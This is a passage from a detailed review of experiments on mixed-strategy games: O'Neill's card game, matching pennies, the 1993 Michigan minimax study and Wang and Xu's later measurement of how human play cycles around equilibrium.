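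Two players who switch actions too often for random play, as tennis professionals do with their serves, produce no net rotation if they ignore each other. If each switches in 60 per cent of rounds, clockwise and counterclockwise quarter-turns each have probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, because either turn requires one player to switch and the other to stay.

The next table compares this pair with three others in which at least one player reacts to the opponent's last choice.

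| Row player | Column player | Clockwise quarter-turns per 100 rounds | Counterclockwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches 60% of the time | Switches 60% of the time | 24 | 24 |
| Copies the opponent's last choice 60% of the time | Tosses a fair coin | 30 | 20 |
| Copies 60% of the time | Copies 60% of the time | 24 | 24 |
| Copies 60% of the time | Does the opposite 60% of the time | 36 | 16 |

When the column player tosses a coin and the row player copies earlier tosses with some noise, play rotates even though neither player's sequence shows any serial dependence. The row player's sequence is as random as the tosses it copies. The surplus of 10 quarter-turns amounts to two and a half circuits every 100 rounds.

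Players can also respond to each other without producing rotation. If both copy the opponent's last move, the row player's choices shift play clockwise, while those of the column player, who wins by mismatching, shift it counterclockwise by the same amount, so the two effects cancel. Play rotates fastest when each player tends to choose the best reply to the other's last move.

In all four pairs, each combination of faces occurs in a quarter of rounds, and each face wins half the time for each player. All four would therefore pass tests of average frequencies and winning rates. A test for serial dependence would flag the pair that switches too often, even though its play does not rotate, and would miss the pair with the coin-tosser, whose play does rotate.

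Okano found another kind of dependence that produces no rotation. Among individual players, rounds in which both sides showed the joker tended to follow one another, so the column player kept losing with the same card. During such a run, the state stays at one corner.

Brown and Rosenthal's results were therefore consistent with rotation in O'Neill's game but did not establish it. O'Neill had enough data to detect rotation as strong as that of the copier and the coin-tosser. At that strength, a single pair's record of 105 rounds would have contained a surplus of about 10 quarter-turns, with a standard deviation of 7, which is too uncertain to prove anything. Over all 25 pairs, the surplus would have been about 260, with a standard deviation of 36. Researchers returned to O'Neill's game to study its dynamics only decades later.

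### Matching pennies with and without sight of the opponent

Mookherjee and Sopher (1994), in *Learning-Behavior in an Experimental Matching Pennies Game*, had two groups of 10 pairs play matching pennies repeatedly. Only one group received information about the opponent's past choices and payoffs. Among the uninformed players, past experience with each choice affected what they did next. The informed players' choices were considerably closer to independent draws.

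The average frequencies in matching pennies give minimax only weak support, because the equilibrium mixture is half and half, which people would also produce if they chose without thinking about the game.

The uninformed group is more interesting for cycling, because its players can respond to their opponent's choices without seeing them. Suppose a row player repeats a choice after winning and changes it after losing. The row player wins when the faces match, so this rule always selects the column player's last face. For the column player, the same rule selects the opposite of the row player's last face. Two people who follow it 60 per cent of the time would behave exactly like the fastest-rotating pair in the table, knowing only their own results. Mookherjee and Sopher tested whether experience affected choices, not whether the pairs rotated, so we cannot tell from their tests whether this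 happened in their laboratory.

### Larger games and learning from payoffs

Mookherjee and Sopher then studied games with more choices in *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games* (1997). In January 1993, at the Delhi School of Economics, they had 80 master's students play constant-sum games with four or six actions per player. Each student faced one anonymous opponent for 40 rounds, with three to five minutes between rounds to think. Students earned about 150 rupees on average, a quarter of what a student paid for a month's room and board.

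In the four-action game, the equilibrium uses three actions with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8 and never uses the fourth, which is always at least as bad as one of the others. Actual choices were some way off, as the frequencies in the low-stakes version show:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Row players | 28.75% | 20.5% | 44% | 6.75% |
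| Column players | 42.25% | 29.25% | 25.25% | 3.25% |

Raising the prize from 5 to 10 rupees did not materially reduce the deviations, and players chose the inferior action more often at the higher stakes. The running averages generally did not move toward equilibrium.

Mookherjee and Sopher also compared several explanations of how players' choices changed. In all but one group of players, the best explanation was that people favoured actions that had earned them more on average so far. Fictitious play and similar models fitted less well. Players did not give recent rounds more weight than early ones.

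Learning of this kind can make play cycle, because an action's payoff depends on what the opponent has been doing. The published plots would have hidden most of any cycling, because they pool all 10 pairs in each game and pairs that cycle out of step largely cancel one another. If the pairs' timing were unrelated, the swings in the pooled frequency would typically be about a third as large as those in a single pair. Forty rounds is also a short record for players who weigh their whole history equally. The fictitious players in game 6, who weigh history this way, need 45 rounds to complete two cycles.

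Some economists did test predictions about dynamics at this time. Mukherji, Runkle and McCabe (1994), in *An Experimental Study of Learning and Limited Information in Games*, chose a three-person version of matching pennies because two theories of learning make different predictions about it. Under a naive form of Bayesian learning, the game's only equilibrium is locally unstable, so a small disturbance would move play away from it. A more sophisticated form predicts that players who see the whole history will come to expect equilibrium play. They asked whether learning leads to equilibrium, which an experimenter can study without measuring the direction in which play cycles.

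### The effect of a player's own payoffs

Changing one player's payoffs tests equilibrium theory more sharply than symmetric matching pennies does. Suppose the row player earns 1 for matching on either face and the column player earns 1 for a mismatch. The experimenter then raises the row player's reward for matching on heads from 1 to 9. As in game 6, only the other player's equilibrium mixture changes. The row player should still choose heads half the time, while the column player's probability of choosing heads should fall from 1/2 to 1/10. The game is no longer constant-sum, but its best replies still form a cycle.

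In *Games with unique, mixed strategy equilibria*, Ochs (1995) found that people playing games of this type chose the option with their own highest payoff significantly more often than Nash equilibrium predicts, even after 50 rounds. Later experimenters confirmed this own-payoff effect, and McKelvey and Palfrey found that their quantal response equilibrium fitted Ochs's data better than Nash equilibrium did.

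The effect shifts the point around which play would cycle. In the example with the reward of 9, the row player chooses heads with probability 0.50 and the column player with probability 0.10 at the ordinary equilibrium. Under logit dynamics with a payoff sensitivity of λ = 3, play would spiral towards probabilities of 0.80 and 0.15. A count of turns around the ordinary equilibrium would miss small loops around that point.

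## The Michigan experiment of 1993 and its spirals

In 1993, 156 students at the University of Michigan played a series of zero-sum games in randomly matched groups. The experiment tested whether minimax predicts behaviour once people have had time to learn. Binmore, Swierzbinski and Proulx (2001) concluded in *Does Minimax Work?* that it does, and Binmore reprinted the article in his 2007 book *Does Game Theory Work?* The three also plotted the path of play through the square of choice shares. In some groups the path wound around the equilibrium in the direction of the best replies.

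### Thirteen groups and seven games

Binmore and colleagues date the experiment to 1993, so Wang and Xu are wrong to place it at the end of the 1990s. Each of the 13 sessions had six row players and six column players, and each row player was randomly paired with a column player in every round. A session ran for 825 rounds, beginning with two practice games followed by five real ones. Four of the real games had mixed equilibria and lasted 150 rounds each. The other had a saddle point, a pair of pure strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone, and lasted 75 rounds.

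Only the first real game is a 2×2 game with a mixed equilibrium. The third, fourth and fifth are larger, and Binmore and colleagues analysed them through companion games, the 2×2 games that remain after removing dominated strategies or merging interchangeable ones. Wang and Xu list these equilibria and directions:

| Real game | Rounds | Equilibrium (p, q) | Direction of best replies |
|---|---|---|---|
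| 1 | 150 | (1/6, 5/6) | Counterclockwise |
| 2 | 75 | Saddle point | No rotation |
| 3 | 150 | (1/6, 2/3) | Counterclockwise |
| 4 | 150 | (1/3, 1/3) | Clockwise |
| 5 | 150 | (2/5, 2/5) | Clockwise |

The fifth equilibrium is the same as that of O'Neill's card game once the plain cards are merged. A companion game leaves out some of what subjects do, because switching between two merged strategies does not change the state and play of a dominated strategy cannot be plotted in the square. Game 1 is therefore the cleanest case.

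The direction of best replies reverses between the third game and the fourth, although the subjects stay the same. This helps detect cycling, because a habit unrelated to payoffs could produce the predicted change only if it happened to reverse at the same moment.

Groups of six also have an advantage over the groups of four in the Bonn experiments, where at least one player always had a reason to switch. With groups of six, the state moves on a grid of 49 points, and in three of the four mixed games one of those points is the equilibrium. In game 1, a group is at equilibrium when one row player chooses the first row and five column players choose the first column. Each player's two choices then earn the same against the current shares, so nobody has a reason to switch.

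Binmore and colleagues paid subjects in lottery tickets for a prize. Since subjects could only win or not win, anyone who follows expected utility theory would want as many tickets as possible, however much they dislike risk. With cash payments, the game might not have been zero-sum, because a cautious player and a bold one may value the same gamble differently. The method does assume that people value a given increase in their chance of winning equally, whatever their chance was before.

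Live graphs showed subjects their own payoffs and the median payoff, so anyone falling behind could see it and switch strategies. Switching for this reason doesn't require knowing the opponents' shares. If the first row has been earning more than the second and some subjects move to it, the state still shifts toward the best replies.

The long games and constant feedback fit Binmore's long-standing argument that game theory should predict well only when the game is simple, the rewards are adequate and players have ample time for trial and error.

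### Average choices in game 1

The equilibrium of a 2×2 zero-sum game and the direction of its best replies determine all its payoffs, apart from the unit of measurement and a constant. The reason is that the row player's expected payoff always equals the value of the game plus a multiple of (p − p\*)(q − q\*), where p\* and q\* are the equilibrium shares. Game 1 is therefore equivalent to a game with these payoffs to the row player, which the column player loses:

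| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 0 | 5 |
| Second row | 1 | 0 |

The row player earns 5(1 − q) on average from the first row and q from the second, so the two payoffs are equal at q = 5/6. The column player loses 1 − p on average in the first column and 5p in the second, so the two losses are equal at p = 1/6.

Row players in the experiment chose the first row with an overall frequency of 0.314, against an equilibrium prediction of 0.167. The frequency was 0.251 in the last 50 of the 150 rounds, which implies an average of about 0.346 over the first 100, slightly closer to one half than to the equilibrium. The gap from equilibrium in the last 50 rounds was 0.084, less than half the gap in the first 100.

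Binmore and colleagues rejected exact equality between the observed and predicted frequencies. The 13 groups made 11,700 row choices in game 1, and if those choices had been independent, the gap of 0.147 would be about 43 standard errors. That figure overstates the precision because members of a group influence one another. Still, the gap is much larger than the two percentage points that let Brown and Rosenthal reject the predicted frequencies in O'Neill's data. Anyone who defends the prediction for game 1 on the grounds that no theory is exactly correct has to excuse an observed frequency almost twice the predicted one.

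The payoffs suggest why row players erred on that side. The first row can never be more than 1 point worse than the second, because q cannot rise above 1, while the second can be as much as 5 points worse than the first. Using the first row too often therefore risks a smaller loss than using the second too often. Even if every column player had exploited the average frequency of 0.314 by always choosing the first column, the row players' average payoff would have fallen only from 0.83 points to 0.69.

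Quantal response equilibrium turns this asymmetry into a numerical prediction. With payoffs in the units of the table, a sensitivity of λ = 2.35 puts its rest point at p = 0.314 and q = 0.889. Raising λ to 3.9 moves p to 0.251. The row frequencies are therefore consistent with people who learn to respond more sharply to payoffs as the game goes on and settle temporarily some distance from the minimax mixture. They are equally consistent with people still moving toward minimax. One row frequency per period cannot distinguish these explanations, because λ can be chosen to fit it.

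### How near is near?

Binmore and colleagues also looked at how often play was near the equilibrium, which tests their claim more directly than checking for exact equality. The result is hard to judge without knowing what perfect equilibrium play would look like in such small groups.

If all 12 players of game 1 mixed independently in the equilibrium proportions, exactly one row player would choose the first row in only 40 per cent of rounds. The state would be exactly at the equilibrium in 16 per cent of rounds, and within one person of it among both the row and the column players in 88 per cent. If everyone tossed a coin instead, the state would be within that distance in 12 per cent of rounds. Time spent near the equilibrium therefore distinguishes minimax very well from coin-tossing.

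The share of rounds spent within one person of equilibrium on each side distinguishes minimax less well from a moderate error. If the column players mixed correctly while each row player chose the first row with probability 0.314, that share would still be about 67 per cent. The measure also does not reflect the order in which states occurred, so a group could spend most of its time near the equilibrium and circle it throughout.

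### What smoothing does to a path

Binmore and colleagues plotted moving averages over six plays because the raw path in a group of six jumps back and forth across the grid and is hard to follow. The averaged paths look like continuous curves. Wang and Xu reproduce two of them, one from the third real game, where the predicted direction is counterclockwise, and one from the fifth, where it is clockwise.

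Averaging can make random data look like this too. As Weisstein explains in *Slutzky-Yule Effect*, a moving average may generate an irregular oscillation that the original data do not contain. Eugen Slutsky, a Soviet statistician, demonstrated this in 1927 with random numbers drawn from a public lottery. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *The Meaning of Slutsky*, his processed numbers formed waves indistinguishable from business cycles.

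The effect arises because two neighbouring six-play averages have five plays in common, so their correlation is 5/6 even if the plays are independent. In game 1, averaging equilibrium play over six rounds would cut the typical jump between successive points to a sixth of its original size, but the spread of the points only to about two fifths of its original size. The path would therefore move in small steps across a fairly wide area.

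Such a path also appears to have a rhythm. For a series with normally distributed noise, the average number of rounds between upward crossings of the mean is 360 degrees divided by the angle whose cosine is the correlation between neighbouring points. With no smoothing, the angle is 90 degrees and the interval is four rounds. With a correlation of 5/6, the angle is about 34 degrees and the interval is nearly 11 rounds. At that interval, 150 rounds of purely random play would show 13 or 14 swings in p and about as many in q. Where the two happen to be a quarter of a swing apart, the path forms a loop.

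Smoothing cannot, however, give the loops a preferred direction. If the plays are independent, the record in reverse order is just as likely as the original. Averaging the reversed record gives the same path travelled backwards, so clockwise and counterclockwise loops are equally likely. Each random plot therefore has an even chance of winding mainly in the predicted direction, and about 26 of the 52 plots (four mixed games for each of 13 groups) would do so by luck. A single clear spiral is thus weak evidence of cycling, but agreement across nearly all the groups would be strong evidence, especially if the direction reversed when the payoffs did.

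Smoothing also distorts real cycles. A six-play average removes a six-round cycle, since every average covers one full cycle. It reduces the width of a 12-round cycle by 36 per cent and that of a 24-round cycle by 10 per cent. If a group's cycles slowed during a game, the plotted cycles could grow while the actual ones stayed the same size.

### Shifts towards and away from best replies

Binmore and colleagues supplemented the plots by counting shifts towards and away from best replies. Such a count is more informative than a curve because it shows whether people changed their behaviour in the direction that would have raised their payoffs, however smooth the path looks.

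In game 1, suppose two of the six row players choose the first row and four of the six column players choose the first column. The first row is the better choice because q is below 5/6, and the first column is better because p is above 1/6. If one more row player then switches to the first row and one more column player to the first column, both populations move towards their best replies. The state starts below and to the right of the equilibrium on the square and moves up and to the right, so it turns counterclockwise around the equilibrium.

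The connection between shifts and rotation is exact if each shift is weighted by the incentive behind it. Let x and y be the distances of p and q from their equilibrium values, and let Δx and Δy be the changes in the next round. In game 1, the column players' gain from choosing the first column is proportional to x, and the row players' gain from choosing the first row is proportional to −y by the same factor. The weighted sum of the shifts is therefore proportional to

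xΔy − yΔx.

This is also twice the area that the line from the equilibrium to the state sweeps out in one round, counting counterclockwise movement as positive. So a surplus of weighted shifts towards best replies is the same as net rotation in the predicted direction.

An unweighted count gives equal weight to shifts made for a large gain and shifts made for almost none. It will usually show a weaker pattern than the weighted sum, because near the equilibrium people have little reason to prefer one choice and shift mostly at random. In many rounds, players have no single best reply to move towards. If column players mix at 5/6, exactly five of them choose the first column in 40 per cent of rounds, and the two rows are then equally good.

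If neither population reacts to the other, shifts in the two directions balance on average, as quarter-turns do in matching pennies. Chance correlations between p and q within a round can disturb each population's count, but these effects cancel in the weighted sum of the two counts. An experimenter should therefore judge rotation from both populations together.

A drift in the averages makes little difference. In game 1, the first-row frequency fell from 0.346 to 0.251, a net change of about half a person in a group of six. Ordinary round-to-round changes over 150 rounds add up to well over a hundred times that.

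Wang and Xu later measured the rotation in the 52 unsmoothed records and found the predicted direction in every one, so the spirals in the plots cannot be dismissed as products of the moving average. Net rotation is equivalent to incentive-weighted shifts, apart from a small correction for where each record begins and ends. People in the Michigan experiment must therefore have moved, on the whole, towards the choices that paid better.

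### Quick approach, then wandering

Binmore and colleagues interpreted their results as trial-and-error learning. On their account, play moves quickly close to the minimax mixture because people far from it can gain a lot by changing. Near the mixture, those incentives almost disappear, so play wanders. Minimax then predicts the region where experienced players will be found, but not that their play will settle at one point within it.

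A calculation for game 1 supports the second half of this account. Suppose the column players choose the first column 75 per cent of the time instead of 83 per cent. The first row is then worth half a point more per round than the second, a substantial difference in a game worth 0.83 points to the row player. But the first row pays 5 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, so its payoffs vary a great deal. A row player who compared only their own earnings would need about 20 tries of each row before the true difference equalled one standard error. Watching the opponents' choices is also slow, because it takes about 27 observations to measure q with a standard error equal to its distance from 5/6, and by then q may well have changed.

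The first half fits game 1 less well, because the row frequency averaged more than twice its predicted value over the first 100 rounds, which is not a quick approach by most standards. The equilibrium of that game lies near a corner of the square, where the two possible mistakes differ most in how much payoff they lose. It was also the first game the subjects played for real.

If people near the equilibrium had no effective incentives, their movements would have no preferred direction. Net rotation in the predicted direction means that they were still responding to payoffs at least part of the time, so the "wandering" is better described as a weak response mixed with a great deal of chance. Vanishing incentives still explain why play does not settle exactly on the equilibrium, but they don't explain why it rotates. Rotation requires each population to react to the other with some delay.

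### Learning and the independence test

Brown and Rosenthal had objected that players of O'Neill's game did not choose independently from round to round, as minimax requires. Binmore and colleagues replied that people who are learning cannot choose independently, because learning means letting earlier results affect later choices. If experienced players reach the minimax mixture this way, their choices must depend on the past until they get there, and counting this dependence against minimax rules out the process by which they learn to play it.

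This is convincing against one use of the test. Serial dependence in a record that includes the learning period does not show that play is failing to approach minimax. Nor does it show that players reject minimax as a guide to their opponents' eventual behaviour, since a player who expects opponents to settle into minimax may still want to exploit them before they do.

The reply is less successful against dependence that lasts. If learning ended, the dependence it causes should fade, and an experimenter could run the test on late rounds alone. Brown and Rosenthal found no sign that O'Neill's players came closer to minimax with experience. A defender could answer that learning never ends, because players cannot know that their opponents have stopped changing. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009), in *Testing the TASP*, give theoretical support for that answer. In models where people choose noisily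 and give recent rounds more weight than early ones, play can come close to equilibrium but never quite loses its dependence on the past. The argument still doesn't cover some kinds of dependence. For example, learning from payoffs gives players no reason to alternate between two choices merely to look random.

Giving up independence also weakens minimax, which then predicts only averages. Those averages can be correct even when behaviour is very far from random. Cason and colleagues give the example of the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., whose average converges to one half although each term is predictable from the one before. They also cite pricing experiments in which average frequencies came close to equilibrium while prices kept cycling. An economist who accepts the reply to Brown and Rosenthal can therefore no longer use averages close to equilibrium as evidence against cycling.

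Binmore's case is strongest as a claim about where play goes. The frequency of the first row in game 1 moved towards its minimax value, even though the equilibrium of that game is far from the half-and-half mixture that people might choose without thinking. Over the last 50 rounds, the observed frequency was 0.08 from the minimax value and 0.25 from one half, so the mixed equilibrium predicts those rounds better than coin-tossing does.

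### A lasting orbit or unfinished convergence

The averages in game 1 are hard to reconcile with closed orbits of the replicator equation. On a closed orbit of any size, the first row's share should average 0.167 over whole circuits. It could average 0.314 over 150 rounds only if the groups completed no circuits, or so few that the unfinished part dominated the average. In either case, the plots could not show repeated winding around the equilibrium.

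The starting point creates a second problem for the replicator equation. If a large population began game 1 with half its members playing each strategy, the equation would put it on an orbit where p rises to 0.645 and then falls to 0.004, while q varies between 0.355 and 0.996. Play that starts near the middle of the square and later stays mostly near the equilibrium must have moved inwards, which the standard replicator equation cannot produce.

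Under logit dynamics, with the λ of 2.35 that reproduces the average row frequency, a loop near the rest point would shrink to about 5 per cent of its width in a single circuit. Rotation could last through a 150-round game only if chance kept moving the state away from the centre, as it does in every round with groups of six. Independent mixing alone would typically put the state about 0.21 from the equilibrium of game 1. An inward spiral under constant disturbance would be expected to produce both the falling averages and the continued turning.

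Cason and colleagues list three explanations for play that is still not independent when an experiment ends: it may be diverging, it may only ever approximate equilibrium, or it may converge given more time. The movement of the averages in game 1 counts against divergence. Choosing between the other two requires comparing the rotation early and late in each game, and 150 rounds provide little data for that. *Do cycles dissipate when subjects must choose simultaneously?* (Xu and Wang, 2012) reports a random-matching experiment with rock-paper-scissors in which the net rotation became statistically detectable only after between 100 and 150 rounds from each of 12 groups. Each third of a Michigan game has only 50 rounds.

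## The 2012 reanalysis of the Michigan data

Binmore and colleagues described the movement of play with smoothed plots and counts of shifts. In March 2012, Wang and Xu of Zhejiang University used data from Joe Swierzbinski to measure the rotation in each group's raw record. The direction they found is hard to dispute, but their explanation of the rotation's strength is much less convincing.

### The cross product of successive states

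Draw an arrow from the lower left corner of the square to the state (p, q), and another to the next round's state (p′, q′). The cross product of the two arrows is

pq′ − qp′.

It is positive if the second arrow is counterclockwise from the first and negative if it is clockwise. Its absolute value is twice the area of the triangle formed by the corner and the two states.

Suppose five of the six row players choose the first row and one of the six column players chooses the first column, so the state is (5/6, 1/6). In the next round it is (4/6, 3/6). The cross product of the two states is 5/6 × 3/6 − 1/6 × 4/6 = 11/36. The reverse move would give −11/36. Wang and Xu add up these products over all the rounds of a game.

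The sum can be measured from the corner, even though play is supposed to turn around the equilibrium, because every closed loop contributes twice its area wherever the origin is. The contribution is positive if the loop runs counterclockwise and negative if it runs clockwise. Suppose the state goes from (1/6, 1/6) to (2/6, 1/6), then to (2/6, 2/6), then to (1/6, 2/6) and back to the start. The four products are −1/36, 2/36, 2/36 and −1/36. Two of the steps look clockwise from the corner, but the loop runs counterclockwise and the products add up to 2/36, which is twice its area.

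If the path doesn't close, the origin matters slightly. The sum measured from the corner exceeds the sum measured from the equilibrium (p\*, q\*) by

p\*(q at the end − q at the start) − q\*(p at the end − p at the start).

All the states in between cancel.

Because the total is insensitive to the origin, it can't be used to identify the point that play circles. Zia, Weiss and colleagues (2016) show in *Manifest and Subtle Cyclic Behavior in Nonequilibrium Steady States* that once a random process has settled into a steady state, its average rotation is the same from any origin. The total also doesn't separate the speed of play from the size of its loops. On a circle, the contribution per round is the angular speed times the squared radius, so a few wide circuits and many narrow ones can add up to the same number.

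An alternative is to add up the angles through which the state turns. Angles are easier to picture, but as Zia and colleagues point out, they give too much weight to movement close to the origin, where a tiny step can be a large turn. At the origin, the cross product is zero but the angle is undefined, which would be a serious problem in real game 1, where groups of six can land exactly on the equilibrium.

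### Totals for the five real games

Wang and Xu number the games from 1 to 7, including the two unpaid practice games, so their games 3 to 7 are real games 1 to 5.

| Real game | Predicted sign | Mean total | Range across the 13 groups | Standard deviation expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | +1.07 | 0.39 to 2.53 | 0.44 |
| 2 (saddle point) | None | +0.07 | −0.42 to 0.56 | |
| 3 | + | +1.07 | 0.44 to 1.72 | 0.53 |
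| 4 | − | −1.96 | −3.06 to −0.92 | 0.65 |
| 5 | − | −2.28 | −4.33 to −0.94 | 0.71 |

In the four games with mixed equilibria, all 52 totals have the predicted sign. In the saddle-point game, where no rotation is expected, nine totals are positive and four negative, and their mean does not differ significantly from zero.

Each circuit of a circle with radius 1/6, the distance the state moves when one person switches, adds about 0.17 to the total. The mean totals over 150 plays therefore equal about 6 such circuits in real games 1 and 3, 11 in real game 4 and 13 in real game 5. If the circles had twice the radius, just over three circuits would account for the total in real game 5.

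Strang (2024), in *A Theoretical Review of Area Production Rates as Test Statistics*, stresses that an observed total means little until it is compared with the rotation that chance alone could produce. The last column of the table makes that comparison, using 12 players mixing independently at equilibrium as the chance baseline. About a third of the 52 totals lie within two standard deviations of zero, so an experimenter with only one of those records could not have concluded much. The averages over 13 groups are much stronger evidence of rotation, lying 7 to 12 standard errors from zero.

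The spread between groups leads to the same conclusion. The column Wang and Xu label "S.E." contains standard deviations. In real game 1 the standard deviation is 0.58, so the standard error of the mean is 0.16, and the mean of 1.07 is more than six standard errors from zero.

Measuring from the corner could have inflated the totals in real games 1 and 3. In real game 1, a group that began with half its members on each strategy and ended at the equilibrium would gain 0.33 from the end-point term without circling. The gain would be 0.25 in real game 3 and zero in real games 4 and 5, whose equilibria lie on the diagonal through the corner. The lowest totals in real games 1 and 3 are 0.39 and 0.44, so they would still be positive without this gain, though it could account for most of the 0.39. For real game 5, *Human Social Cycling Spectrum* repeated the measurement with the origin at the equilibrium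 and found −0.015 per round, the same as −2.28 divided by 150.

That rate is small compared with how much play moves from round to round. Under independent mixing in real game 5, the cross product for a single step, measured from the equilibrium, has a standard deviation of 0.057, nearly four times the average rotation per round. Zia and colleagues distinguish manifest cycling, in which nearly all the movement goes one way, from subtle cycling, in which movement goes both ways but slightly more of it goes one way. Their example of subtle cycling is a pair of coupled springs at different temperatures, whose path has no obvious direction. The Michigan groups cycled subtly, which is why Binmore and colleagues had to smooth their plots before any spiral was visible.

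### How strong is the evidence on direction?

Wang and Xu treat the 52 totals as 52 samples, but they come from only 13 groups, each of which played all four games. If some groups were more attentive to payoffs than others, each group's four results would tend to agree. In the worst case, a single coin toss per group would determine whether its four totals all came out right or all came out wrong. The probability of 13 favourable tosses would still be only 1 in 8,192. The reversal between real games 3 and 4 also rules out a fixed habit of turning one way.

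Wang and Xu also checked whether the rotation lasted, by working backwards from the final round of each game to find how many rounds they needed before the average rotation differed from zero at the 1 per cent level. They needed 87 rounds in real game 1, 54 in real game 3, 37 in real game 4 and 20 in real game 5. Testing many stretches makes a significant result by chance more likely, so these figures make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, but play was still rotating late in every game.

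This counts against Binmore and colleagues' explanation that dependence on past rounds is a by-product of learning, because subjects who had already played about 800 rounds were still rotating in the last 20. A defender of minimax could reply that each new game gave them something new to learn. Wang and Xu accept that the average choices support minimax. They reject only the requirement that players randomise independently, and they allow that 150 rounds may be too few for players to achieve this.

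Play rotated in the same direction in other experiments with O'Neill's card game, on which real game 5 was based. *Human Social Cycling Spectrum* applied the measure to how often each side showed the joker in O'Neill's 1987 data and found a rotation of −0.038 per round. A full circuit of the square's corners counts as 2, so each fixed pair completed about two net circuits in 105 rounds. Over all 25 pairs, the rotation was nearly six standard deviations from the average expected under independent equilibrium play. Play also rotated the same way in four data sets from Okano's experiments, some with individuals and some with teams, at rates between −0.033 and −0.053.

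All the competing adjustment models predict these directions, so the 52 totals are evidence against independent play but do not favour replicator dynamics over the other models.

### Strength and the replicator prediction

Wang and Xu also compared the strength of rotation in each game with the angular speed that replicator dynamics predicts near its equilibrium, which they calculated from the eigenvalues of the linear equations. They reported that the games' order by strength of rotation exactly matched the predicted order.

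| Real game | Mean total, ignoring sign | Predicted speed, rescaled payoffs | Predicted speed, payoffs as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.139 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 0.176 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.96 | 0.222 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 2.28 | 0.240 | 0.80 |

The third column uses their rescaled payoffs, which remove all differences in stakes, so the predicted speed depends only on where the equilibrium lies. The correlation between the rescaled speeds and the mean totals is 0.94.

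The last column is calculated from the unscaled payoffs that Wang and Xu print for the 2×2 companion games. In these units, each player's payoff advantage changes by 6 in real games 1 and 3, by 3 in real game 4 and by 10/3 in real game 5 as the opponents' share goes from 0 to 1. *Human Social Cycling Spectrum*, which keeps O'Neill's payoffs of 1 and −1, also gives 0.8 for real game 5. If a unit of payoff was worth the same in every game, the standard replicator equation predicts the fastest cycling in real game 3, one of the two games with the least rotation, and the correlation falls from 0.94 to −0.67.

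The agreement therefore depends on the rescaling, which is an additional hypothesis about behaviour and not part of the replicator equation. Xu and colleagues later analysed the twelve Bonn games by counting how often play crossed a line, but these games could not be used to test the hypothesis because the stakes used in the rescaling are the same in all of them.

Even with the rescaled speeds, the agreement is weaker than the ranking suggests. Across the 13 groups, the totals for real games 1 and 3 add up to 13.90 and 13.91, although the predicted speed is a quarter higher in real game 3. The difference between real games 4 and 5 is not consistent, since only 7 of the 13 groups rotated more in game 5. The only consistent difference is between the first two mixed games and the last two. In every group, the average total is larger for real games 4 and 5 than for real games 1 and 3.

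The last two mixed games also have equilibria further from the edges than the first two, their best replies run clockwise, and the subjects had more experience when they played them. The predicted speeds happen to rise in the order of play. Numbering the four games from 1 to 4, without using their payoffs, gives a correlation of 0.94 with the totals, as high as the correlation for the replicator prediction.

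The second practice game helps separate the two explanations. It has the same payoffs as real game 4's companion game, so its predicted speed is also 0.222, but the subjects played it much earlier and without money at stake. Its mean total was −0.46 over 100 rounds, or 0.0046 per round, against 0.0131 in real game 4, and two of the 13 groups turned the wrong way. Rotation was therefore nearly three times as strong in the later, paid game. Experience, payment or both must have mattered, although the comparison is imperfect because real game 4 also had additional strategies that the companion game merges. The Michigan design did not vary the order of the games between groups, which could have settled the matter.

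The totals are also hard to compare with speeds because they depend on the size of the loops as well. Wang and Xu assume that rotation is proportional to speed, citing an earlier finding of their own. But groups of six have more room to scatter around an equilibrium near the middle of the square than around one near a corner. Under independent mixing, the mean squared distance from equilibrium is 1.7 times as large in real game 5 as in real game 1. The predicted speed is also 1.7 times as high. If random scatter set the size of the loops, the total would be about three times as large in real game 5. The observed ratio is 2.1, which is more than speed alone predicts but less than speed and scatter together predict, and four games are too few to determine where the error lies.

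Wang and Xu use the strength of rotation to reject one rival model, linear ranking, in which the better of two strategies always receives the same advantage, however large the payoff difference. They argue that this model would make rotation equally strong in all four games. Rotation was stronger in the last two games, but this counts against the model only if experience did not cause the difference.

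### Differences between the groups

Wang and Xu also used these totals to compare groups. They divided each group's total in each game by the average for that game, then averaged the group's four results, so that a typical group scores 1. The scores range from 0.62 to 1.56. They concluded from a Kruskal-Wallis test that groups differ persistently in how strongly they respond to incentives. The test ranks all 52 relative totals and checks whether some groups rank higher than chance would allow. Its statistic was 21.33, just above the 21.03 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level.

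A test that ranks the groups separately within each game suits this design better, because the totals are more spread out in some games than in others. It gives almost the same answer, with a statistic of about 21.4. The result therefore holds under this test too, but one or two different totals could have reversed it.

Some groups were consistent. The group in session 70 was among the four strongest rotators in every game, and the group in session 62 was among the four weakest. The group in session 68 varied more. It had the lowest total in real game 1 and the second lowest in real game 3, but the fourth highest in real game 4, and it was near the bottom again in real game 5.

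Calling the score a "response coefficient" also assumes that stronger rotation means sharper responses to payoffs. A group whose choices swing more widely traces larger loops, so it would score higher even if its members responded to incentives no more reliably than those of other groups. Separating the effect of loop size from that of responsiveness would require measuring each group's loop size as well as its total score.

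## Twelve 2×2 games and the test of predicted cycle frequency, 2008 to 2014

The Michigan data could not separate the effect of the payoffs on rotation from the effect of experience. A better test would use many games with different equilibria and have each group play only one game. Selten and Chmura had collected such data in Bonn for another purpose. Xu and Wang used these data to measure cycling and also ran their own matching-pennies experiment.

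### The velocity of play in matching pennies

Xu and Wang ran 12 sessions on 24 and 25 October 2010 for *Bertrand-Edgeworth-Shapley Cycle in a 2 × 2 Game* (2010). Four row players and four column players met in random pairs for 300 rounds. The row player won 5 points if the two choices matched, and the column player won 5 if they differed. Subjects earned 57.5 yuan on average.

Equilibrium theory predicted play very well by the standards of the early minimax experiments. *Observation of Evolutionary Velocity Field in Matching Pennies Game* (Xu and Wang, 2011) reports average shares of 0.510 and 0.490, against a prediction of 0.5 for each. The groups were also distributed over the 25 points of the grid much as they would be if every player had tossed a coin. They were exactly at the centre in 485 of the 3,576 rounds analysed, compared with about 503 expected from coin-tossing.

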